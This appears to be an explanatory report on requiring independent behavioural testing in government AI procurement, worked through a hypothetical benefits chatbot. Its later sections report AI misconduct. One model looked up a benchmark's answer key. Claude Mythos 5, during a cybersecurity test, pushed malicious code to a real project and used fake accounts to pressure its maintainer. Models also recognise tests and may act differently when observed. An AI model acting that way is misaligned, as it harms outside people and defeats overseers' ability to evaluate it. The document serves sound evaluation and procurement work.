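# Requiring Independent Behavioural Testing or Model Access in AI Procurement

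## What it means to make testing a condition of purchase

Procurement is the process by which a public body works out what goods and services it needs, invites companies to bid, picks a winner, signs a contract and manages it. Governments now buy a good deal of artificial intelligence this way, and they can attach conditions to the purchase. A testing condition bars a vendor from winning or keeping a contract unless its AI is open to behavioural testing or comes with equivalent evidence. The vendor is the company that signs the contract. Behavioural testing means giving an AI system chosen inputs or tasks and judging what it does, rather than reading documents about it.

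Buyers look at behaviour partly because they can see little else. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation warns agencies that vendors rarely grant access to a model's internal workings. Its *Procure with purpose* advises buyers to focus on what the system produces in practice and whether that is good enough for their own context.

The definition covers two arrangements. In the first, the vendor gives someone acting for the buyer access to the system to test it. In the second, the vendor provides a report of tests already run by an independent tester, meaning a person or body that neither the vendor nor the model's maker controls, and the buyer accepts the report in place of its own testing. The second arrangement is useful because many public bodies lack the skill and time to run tests, and a vendor with fifty government customers would rather not go through fifty separate rounds of testing.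 However, it is useful only if the report covers the system the buyer is actually getting.

US federal purchasing rules contain something close to both branches. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a White House memorandum to federal agencies, requires vendors to give agencies "the access and time necessary" for an independent evaluation. An agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, provided that the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". This option is looser than an independent report because it does not require anyone outside the company to have run the system.

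A testing condition requires a vendor to open its product to testing. A vendor that does so fully meets the condition even if the product does badly, unless the buyer has also set a pass mark. A rule that only awards extra points to bidders who allow tests is not a testing condition, because a bidder could refuse and still win on price.

### A chatbot for benefit claimants

The example from here on is an imaginary purchase, in which a state benefits agency buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. The seller is an integrator, a company that assembles products from other firms' components, and it built the chatbot on a model that another company trained. A wrong or harmful answer can lose a claimant money or put her in danger. Someone wrongly told that she does not qualify may never apply, and someone hiding from a violent partner may ask who can see the address on her file. Even uncommon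 faults would affect many people, because the chatbot will handle 200,000 conversations a month. If one conversation in a thousand went badly wrong, that would be 200 a month.

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes a prototype assistant that researchers built for people who receive or apply for SNAP, the US food-benefits programme. They wrote instructions for a language model (the kind of AI that chatbots run on), gave it the programme's policy manual as its core reference, told it to admit uncertainty and added explicit warnings that it could be wrong. They then tried it informally with two experts, a policy manager in a state benefits administration and the director of a partner non-profit, and refined the instructions based on their feedback. This is a reasonable way to build a research prototype. But an agency that bought a product developed this way would have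 only sensible safeguards and two informed opinions, with no measurement of how often the answers are wrong.

### From developer to vendor to buyer

The chatbot purchase involves three parties. The developer trained the underlying model. The integrator, which is the vendor here, added instructions, reference documents and filters. The agency is the buyer and has a contract only with the integrator.

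Both companies shape what a claimant reads. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares language models applying the eligibility rules for UK citizenship, and shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. On the English-language requirement, every frontier model tested (the most capable kind) scored 100%, while GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, scored 48.8%. That is about what guessing would achieve, since the models had to say only whether an applicant was eligible. On a simpler requirement every model tested scored 100%, which suggests that a buyer who tests only the easy rules could miss the difference. These are two isolated requirements in one country's law, and the gap may be narrower elsewhere. But an integrator can move its chatbot to a cheaper model without changing the product's name or screens.

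The integrator's additions matter too, and the developer's test results will not cover them. Federal guidance from December 2025 requires a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose the controls it has added to modify the model's output, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025).

The chain also creates a legal difficulty, because the integrator can promise the agency access to the finished chatbot, which it controls, but not to the developer's model unless the developer has agreed. Contract lawyers deal with this through a flow-down, which requires the vendor to bind its own suppliers to a term of the main contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US federal government's central purchasing agency, has used one in a new clause on protecting government data. The June draft covered developers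 who may not be party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026), and the final version still covers subcontractors that develop the model (the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). A right to test the developer's model would need a similar flow-down.

### When in a purchase the condition applies

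A public purchase runs through several stages, and the buyer can ask for different things at each.

The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to seek demonstrations and tests during market research, where practicable, in settings that closely resemble actual use. Federal staff also have USAi, a shared platform on which, as GSA describes it, they can explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". The standards agency NIST says its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreed to help GSA develop evaluation methods for the platform, covering performance, security and how well the models function in users' real workflows. A buyer can learn from these trials what it can reasonably ask for, but the trials don't bind either side.

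A testing condition normally has to appear in the tender, the buyer's published invitation to bid, so that companies can price the work of complying or decide not to bid. How far the buyer can set its own terms depends on what it is buying. *Contract clauses*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public buyers, distinguishes off-the-shelf products, where the buyer checks the vendor's standard licence terms for gaps against its own requirements, from customised ones, where it can write those requirements into the contract. The benefits chatbot is awkward because it combines a layer the integrator makes to order with a standard model sold on standard terms.

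Before awarding a contract, the buyer can test the systems on offer and reject any bidder who refuses to allow it. The memorandum requires federal agencies to do such testing "to the greatest extent practicable", which could allow them to sign first and test later. It has a stricter requirement for the period after signing, when the contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year, using test data that the vendor should not be able to see. Repeat testing matters because the product changes. The memorandum also encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before it goes live, and that the vendor roll back to the old version if it does not.

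A renewal gives the buyer a second chance to say no. The federal rules use this chance by covering any option to extend an existing contract that an agency exercises more than 180 days after April 3, 2025, so older contracts come under the rules as they are extended. The issue is more pressing for the states. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari report that governments acquire AI both by buying it directly and by renewing broader technology contracts that now include AI features. Governments also use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it without running their own competition. If the benefits agency got its chatbot through a renewal or a cooperative contract, there might be no tender of its own in which to put the condition. A rule that applied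 only to new tenders would miss both cases, possibly for a long time, since some of these contracts run for a decade or more.

### Four things that resemble it

A testing condition applies only to companies that want the contract, and a company that refuses it loses at most the sale, whereas a law binding every developer applies whether or not they sell to the government and penalises those that break it. The federal memorandum separates purchasing from regulation by stating that it does not govern agencies' regulation of how others use AI. A purchasing rule can still be useful where a law already applies. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of the algorithms at a public employment agency, notes that the European Union's AI Act already demands documentation and oversight for high-risk systems, but still recommends that public buyers insist, before deployment, on enough documentation,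 operational data and evaluation information for an independent assessment. Without such a requirement, the body using the system may lack what it needs to govern a product that somebody else made.

In a voluntary testing agreement, a developer lets a government body examine its models, and no purchase depends on the agreement. In May 2026, CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The evaluations concern national security, so a benefits agency would learn little from the results about whether a chatbot gets an appeal deadline right. The terms can also change, and NIST says it renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary.

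A framework described as voluntary may not be voluntary in practice, though. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Even if developers feel bound by the framework, it is of little use to a purchasing officer who cannot read it.

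A product certificate records that a product or company met a fixed standard on a particular date. Many of the certificates software vendors show buyers concern security. ThinkTech's *AI Vendor Due Diligence*, a list of questions for buyers, advises asking for the latest audit report behind a certification such as SOC 2, which covers a company's handling of data, rather than relying on the certification alone. Federal agencies have an internal counterpart, the authorisation to operate, which an official must grant on security grounds before a system goes into use. The benefits chatbot could have all of these and still give claimants the wrong income limit.

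The documentation request is the hardest to tell apart from a testing condition, because it too can be a condition of purchase. The December 2025 federal guidance makes such a request. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, it rules out no particular model and only requires the vendor to say how the model was built, trained and modified. The documents may describe tests, since Fox Rothschild lists bias evaluations and benchmark scores among the things a vendor can supply. Kim and Kesari want the states to go further and make a vendor fact sheet mandatory for both award and renewal. A vendor without one would lose the contract, but the condition would still be about documents. If a vendor could comply without anyone outside the company ever running the system, the buyer has asked for documentation. By this standard, the federal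 memorandum's second branch, where the vendor tests itself and hands over reproducible results, becomes a testing condition only when someone outside the company reproduces them.

### What the drafter has to settle

An official who sets out to write a testing condition for the benefits chatbot will not find much to copy in existing state contracts. Kim and Kesari analysed thousands of them from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. Federal experience is hard to borrow as well. GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the agencies it reviewed were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and it gave contract terms on testing as an example of what they were failing to pass on. So the official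 has to work through the questions more or less from the beginning:

- What is tested? It could be the developer's bare model or the finished chatbot, and the tasks could run from income limits to a claimant in danger. *Applied and Filtered* argues against fixing one audit procedure in advance for all systems, and would have each organisation justify the method and benchmarks it chose.
- Who tests? The agency's own staff may not know how. The integrator knows how, and has a contract to lose.
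- With what access? Model access is the technical and legal ability to run tests on a model. It ranges from a public chat window up to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which let whoever holds them run and alter it.
- What may substitute? The developer has probably published test results of its own, but for a model without the integrator's instructions and the state's benefits manual.
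- Who imposes the rule? One agency can write it into one contract, or a budget office or legislature can require it of every agency. The federal memorandum binds federal agencies only, so the state has to act for itself.
- What follows a failure? The agency might demand a repair, hold back payment, return to an earlier version or end the contract. If the contract is silent, the agency may find itself holding a bad test result and a chatbot that it still has to pay for.

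The agency's choice of what to test affects whose consent it needs. If it wants to test only the finished chatbot, by putting claimants' questions to it and marking the replies, the integrator can probably grant everything the tester needs. If the agency wants to examine the underlying model, it needs the consent of a developer with which it has no contract, and it must get that consent through the integrator before signing.

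## What behavioural tests can and cannot show a buyer

Even if the integrator lets the benefits agency ask the finished chatbot any question, the agency still has to design a test and work out how much it can conclude from a good result.

### Building a test

The tester first names a behaviour, narrowly enough that two people reading the same conversation would agree on whether it happened. "Tells a claimant who qualifies that she doesn't" and "promises a claimant that nobody else can see her address" are narrow enough, but "gives accurate information" is too loose. Some behaviours are abilities, such as working out an income limit, and the tester only has to find out whether the system can do them. Others are tendencies, such as guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls testing for bad tendencies "a significantly harder scientific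 problem", because the tester has to establish what a system will do when it has the chance to misbehave.

Next the tester writes the prompts (the inputs the system will receive) and the right answer to each, which takes more work than one might expect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), from Google and Google DeepMind, set out to collect questions that people find easy and leading models sometimes get wrong. They wrote 321 questions, each aimed at a single skill, and then variants of each with different names, wording or layout but the same logic. Four people tried each original question, and the team dropped those that fewer than three got right, leaving 251 groups of questions. An audit then removed 115 of these groups, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguity, a wrong answer in the key or variants that had drifted from the original. An agency writing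 questions about a benefits manual, where the right answer can depend on exactly who lives in a household, should expect to discard many of its own.

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time because the software usually picks words with some randomness, so the tester runs each prompt more than once. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times.

Somebody then has to mark the answers. The agency's caseworkers would probably do it best, but at two minutes a conversation they would need over 30 hours to mark 1,000. Kelly and colleagues had another language model do the grading, using the correct answer and rules about what counts as equivalent. They then had a rival company's model recheck the failures, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. This recheck was meant to catch good answers that the grader had failed. Bad answers that pass are a greater risk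 for a benefits agency, so its caseworkers would also need to re-mark a sample of the passes.

The grader also needs a rule for refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures because their questions were harmless and a model had no good reason to refuse. For the benefits chatbot, "I can't help with that, please call the office" might be a failure on one question and the right answer on another, so the answer key has to include a rule on refusals for each prompt.

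Finally, the buyer should set the pass mark before seeing any results. One mark for the whole test is rarely enough. The agency could accept a chatbot that gets 2% of questions about office hours wrong, but not one that falsely reassures 2% of people in danger. Knowing how well people do can also help. On the original questions that were kept in *Humanity's First Exam*, a person working alone got 90.8% right, although the questions were supposed to be easy. The agency could put its own prompts to its phone staff and see how often they make mistakes.

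### Four kinds of test

A fixed benchmark gives every system the same questions, so an agency can use it to compare bidders, and it is cheap to repeat. But questions leak, and a capable model may recognise the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case disclosed in March 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. While working through a web-research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the form of the questions that they came from a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private for this kind of reason. An agency that publishes its test questions in the tender is unlikely to learn much from the answers.

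In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, experts try to make the system fail and adjust their approach to its responses. For the benefits chatbot, the experts might be a welfare lawyer and someone who works with victims of domestic violence. They can find failures that nobody thought to put on a list. However, their results don't give a failure rate. If they find ten bad answers in an afternoon of looking for them, the system might fail in one ordinary conversation in a hundred, or one in a million.

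Automated multi-turn probing uses another model to look for failures. That model plays the user through a long conversation, and a grader reads the transcript. The method can find failures that only appear late in a conversation, for instance after a claimant mentions in her tenth message that her son has moved out. A tester can run hundreds of these conversations overnight. But a simulated claimant may not write much like a real one, and the system under test may detect that the user is simulated.

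An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by sending an email or changing a record. To test an agent, the buyer's tester gives it a task and its tools in a contained copy of its working environment, then checks what it did as well as what it wrote. The chatbot in the running example only answers questions. If the integrator later lets it file appeals or update addresses, good results from a question-and-answer test will not show how it handles those actions.

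### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agency runs 1,000 test conversations and finds nothing wrong. Let *p* be the true share of conversations that go badly. If each trial is independent of the others, the chance of seeing *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agency can ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became an unlikely piece of luck, with "unlikely" meaning a chance of 5%:

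(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, *n* tests with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

At 200,000 conversations a month, the bound translates into people:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad conversations a month this still allows |
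|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 20 |

The true failure rate may be far below this upper bound, even zero, but the agency can't tell from the test. A chatbot that fails in one conversation in 1,000 would still pass all 1,000 trials about 37% of the time. A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%, or roughly 950 conversations a month.

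Marking 30,000 conversations by hand at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so a test of that size needs an automatic grader, whose mistakes affect the result. If the grader catches 80% of bad answers, a clean run of *n* trials counts as only 0.8*n* trials. The bound for 1,000 trials then rises to 0.375%, or 750 conversations a month.

Testing rare but serious cases separately takes fewer trials. Suppose 100 of the month's 200,000 conversations come from people hiding from someone violent. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would more likely than not include none of them. If the tester instead writes 300 different prompts for that situation and the chatbot handles them all well, the upper bound on failures is 1% of those 100 conversations, or one a month. Random sampling would need 600,000 clean trials to give the same assurance. Separate testing works only for dangers that someone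 has anticipated.

### When the trials are not independent

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. An agency might reach 1,000 trials by asking 100 questions ten times each. If the chatbot always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the agency has effectively run only 100 trials. The bound is then 3%, or up to 6,000 bad conversations a month.

*Humanity's First Exam* gives some idea of how far real models are from that extreme. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try, 97.9% at least once in four tries, and 97.5% all four times. These figures are so close that when it failed a prompt, it must nearly always have failed it again. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, was much more erratic, scoring 68.7% on a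 single try, 83.6% at least once in four, and 52.6% all four times. The agency should therefore spend its budget on new questions when testing a strong model, but repeating questions is worthwhile for a weak one.

The main measure is stricter. A model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, with no errors in the sixteen answers. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this measure, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell to 18.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the single-try measure and by 29.4 points on the stricter one.

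Part of this drop occurs because even a small error rate compounds over sixteen tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have passed all sixteen about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Models from different companies often fail on the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models rarely failed the other three.

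A single accuracy figure doesn't show a benefits agency whether a system's failures are bunched or scattered, and the two harm claimants differently. When failures are bunched, a claimant with unusual circumstances gets the same wrong answer however often she asks, whereas scattered failures mean that two claimants in identical circumstances get different answers.

The percentages don't carry over to a benefits chatbot. Kelly and colleagues kept questions because some model had failed them, so they are harder for models than everyday enquiries. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The models also worked without instructions or reference documents, which an integrator would supply. But one kind of error, found in 8% of wrong answers, looks relevant. The model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise.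 Claimants whose cases look standard except for one fact would be exposed to this error.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that test inputs resemble real ones. Claimants write in fragments, on phones, sometimes in their second language, and they may be frightened or angry. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite UK AISI work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points between inputs phrased as questions and inputs phrased in other ways. "Does owning a car rule me out?" and "I know I can't get this because I own a car" should get the same answer, but a test containing only questions would not show whether they do. The best source of prompts is probably the agency's own phone and email records, with names removed.

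### An outside test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

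The institute then tried to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation with simulated responses, so that nothing the model did could reach the real internet. They edited the running summary the model relied on during the long task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Even with 16 of these edits, the model carried on with the attack in every run they observed. When they stopped and asked it directly, however, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A buyer who had interviewed this model about its conduct would have wrongly concluded from its answers that it would not carry out such an attack.

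The researchers also built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

These results may reflect rapid improvement among the Claude models. However, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend) was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the better scores to better alignment, because the newer models may have spotted the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this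 point.

GPT-5.5's zero also needs careful interpretation. In its written reasoning, practical obstacles were the main grounds for stopping and objections to the attack itself were less common, so it might do worse where the attack was easier. With only 100 scenarios, even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of about 3% on similar scenarios.

A benefits chatbot has no tools for attacking anyone, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that their findings extend beyond cybersecurity exercises. But the case shows the value of having an outsider run the system and read everything it wrote. They also note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning contained an excuse for it.

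### "It passed, so it is safe to buy"

A purchasing officer with a good test report in hand may reason as follows:

- The test covered the behaviours that could hurt claimants.
- The tester tried hard enough to bring out failures that exist.
- The chatbot behaved in the test as it behaves with real claimants.
- The chatbot that claimants will use is the one the tester tested.
- So it is safe to buy.

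Any of the four premises can be false even if the tester did nothing wrong and reported every number correctly. Showing that a chatbot can fail takes much less evidence. One transcript in which it promises a frightened claimant that nobody can see her address shows that it can do so, whatever else the test left out.

No test can include everything a claimant might type, and an overall score doesn't measure what the test leaves out. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues planned a category on calculations with dates and times, but none of its questions passed their quality checks. An agency that picked a model by its overall score would have no evidence from the exam on whether the model can count the days to an appeal deadline.

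The premise that the test covers what could go wrong is the easiest to make true, at least for known dangers. The agency can list how a wrong answer could make someone lose money or put them in danger, ask caseworkers and claimants' advocates what it has missed, and check whether the test covers each item. The report should list what the tester left out as well as what they included.

The value of a "no failures found" result depends on how hard the testers looked. UK AISI reports that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use in a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique for producing inputs that get past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. A tester with a week and a small budget might have found no way past those safeguards.

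How much this matters depends on who will use the chatbot. Most claimants aren't trying to trick it, and for them a large sample of ordinary questions is a fair test. But a violent man might pose as his former partner to get her new address, and he may be patient. To judge whether the chatbot would resist him, the agency would want to know how many hours the testers spent trying to trick it, which methods they used and whether they got better with practice.

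**Recognition.** Recent research has challenged the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use more than any other assumption behind behavioural testing. Whether a model can tell that someone is testing it is a separate question from whether this changes what it does.

The evidence is fairly clear that models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model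 that can recognise a test when asked may not check for one otherwise.

Some evidence suggests that models notice they are being tested without being prompted to consider it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts for Mythos Preview on Anthropic's main behavioural tests. A buyer who saw only the models' answers would miss most of this.

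Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more disputed. The strongest evidence that it does comes from experiments by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, described by Vishwarupe and colleagues. The model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites further studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did next. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so both results could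 be right.

When there is an effect, it can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, under a limit of 10%. If misbehaviour is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the true figure is 25%. They also prove that a tester can never detect such a gap from an average score. One system might behave perfectly whenever the setting looks like a test and fail whenever it doesn't, while another fails half the time in both settings. A tester who runs equal numbers of trials in each setting and averages the results will score both systems at 50%. More trials don't help either. After 30,000 clean trials in a setting that looks like a test, the agency can tightly bound how often the chatbot fails in such settings, but not how often it fails in real use.

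Recognising a test would probably affect the benefits chatbot's caution more than its factual accuracy. A model that recognises a test still can't give an income limit it doesn't know, so factual errors should show up anyway. But if recognition makes the model refuse and hedge more, the chatbot could appear careful about people in danger during the test and be less careful with a real person in March. This is an extrapolation, because nearly all the research so far concerns sabotage, deception and harmful requests.

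Evaluators have responded in several ways. UK AISI says it is working on making tests more realistic. Another approach is to run matched tasks in settings that look like tests and settings that look like ordinary use, and compare the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure based on this comparison, in which the tester certifies only the claims that hold up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a more direct method. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Hardly any public buyers have the model access this requires.

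One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis because it so often treated its surroundings as simulated, and a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse than it would in real use. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5, after all, called a real person simulated while attacking him. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes more broadly that tests before release can't provide most of the protection, and that staged introduction, live monitoring and incident handling have to provide much of it instead.

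An agency can run the same kind of matched comparison at little cost. Staff could take old enquiries from its records, typos included, and send them through the public chat window without telling the integrator when. They could then send the same questions as a tidy numbered list and see whether the chatbot handles them differently. If it does, the agency would know that results from the tidy list are not a safe guide to how the chatbot handles real enquiries. The difference wouldn't prove that the chatbot had recognised a test, since the tidier wording alone might explain it.

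A test result can stop being valid after a small change to the system. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much working-out a model does before it answers. On mathematical and rule-following questions, it scored 97.5% on their strict consistency measure at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. High effort generally costs more, so an integrator on a fixed price has a reason to lower the setting after the test. The chatbot would still run on Gemini 4 Carbon, so the buyer could not detect the change from the model's name.

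The model can also change without the integrator doing anything. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but couldn't include it in the final results because Google had retired it by then and was routing its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A product built on the older model would have switched to the new one too. This is a reason to test again after changes. The report also has to name the exact model version, the effort setting, the integrator's instructions and the edition of the benefits manual, because otherwise the agency can't check that claimants are getting the chatbot that passed.

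## Who counts as an independent tester

A test report can describe the chatbot, its settings and the manual correctly and still be too favourable because its writer stood to lose from a bad result. A testing condition must therefore specify who may test the chatbot.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify tests by the tester's relationship to the product. In a first-party test, a company examines its own product. In a second-party test, the customer examines it or hires someone to do so. In a third-party test, the examiner claims to be independent of both and usually works to a standard set in advance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses these definitions to compare audits across industries, and counts a government's test of AI it is buying as second-party.

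For the benefits chatbot, the integrator's own quality checks are first-party, and so is the developer's system card, its published account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A test is second-party if the agency's caseworkers run it or the agency hires a consultancy to run it. If the integrator hires the same consultancy to run the same test, many people would call it third-party, the label that sounds most independent, even though the integrator chose and pays the tester. An agency that required only "third-party testing" in its tender might have to accept the result.

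### What "independent" has to cover

When judging whether a tester is independent, it is useful to ask who selects the tester, who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish the results. Raji and colleagues reviewed research from other industries on what happens when the audited company controls these things.

Who chooses the tester matters because people pick lenient examiners when they can. Car owners, for example, are less likely to return to an emissions station that has failed them. A tester's payment also includes any other business it hopes to win from the client. Financial auditors tend to do worse work for clients who seem willing to buy other services from them later, although one study of takeover reports found no such effect on quality. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were also more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. The evidence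 for forcing auditors to rotate is mixed, however, because a new auditor has to learn the client's business from scratch. For the same reason, a tester who already knew the state's benefits manual would be worth keeping.

Audits of two companies that sell AI hiring tools illustrate the problems with scope and publication. Pymetrics helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled the publicity. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

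Raji and colleagues also compare 13 audit schemes, ten of them third-party. In six of those ten, including those for children's products, organic labels and company accounts, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. All six require accreditation, meaning that an official body has recognised the auditor as competent. In the other four, a regulator chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the audited company selects and pays the auditor and decides the scope and access, and if little follow-up is required.

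An integrator could pay for a test without controlling it, provided that the agency chose the tester and wrote the brief. This is a judgement about how such schemes are designed.

People in the AI industry disagree about how much control developers should keep over outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes an arrangement in which developers engage outside assessors at the times and in the depth that seem likely to produce useful results. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for much stricter conditions for outside organisations that work inside frontier AI companies. The companies would not be allowed to own or govern these evaluators, give them other significant business or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluators would keep editorial control and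 could publish after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material.

The letter does not forbid a company from choosing its evaluator or paying it a fixed fee. Raji and colleagues would prefer that audited companies do neither, because an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want to be hired next year. The letter partly addresses this concern by calling for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but it doesn't say where the money would come from. Some signatories run evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in how the funding is arranged.

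### What vendors disclose about themselves

Many public buyers send the vendor a form instead of requiring an outside tester. One of the most widely used is the AI FactSheet from the GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments formed in 2023 and which now has more than 600 public-sector members. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as how a system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. The coalition keeps a registry of completed sheets where governments can look for products.

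Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers separately scored how much each sheet disclosed, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, then settled disagreements by discussion.

The vendors were best at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got full marks on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy. Vendors who did give numbers often said little about how they had tested the tool. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the benefits agency received that answer, it couldn't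 tell whether the test questions had been about office hours or about who counts as part of a household.

The interviews help explain the omissions. Because the coalition makes sheets public, vendors treat them partly as advertising and worry that competitors will read them. One vendor answered the performance question by saying that the time it takes to write a report fell by 70 to 90 percent. Other vendors wanted to say more but couldn't, because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it. The integrator selling the benefits chatbot would be in the same position.

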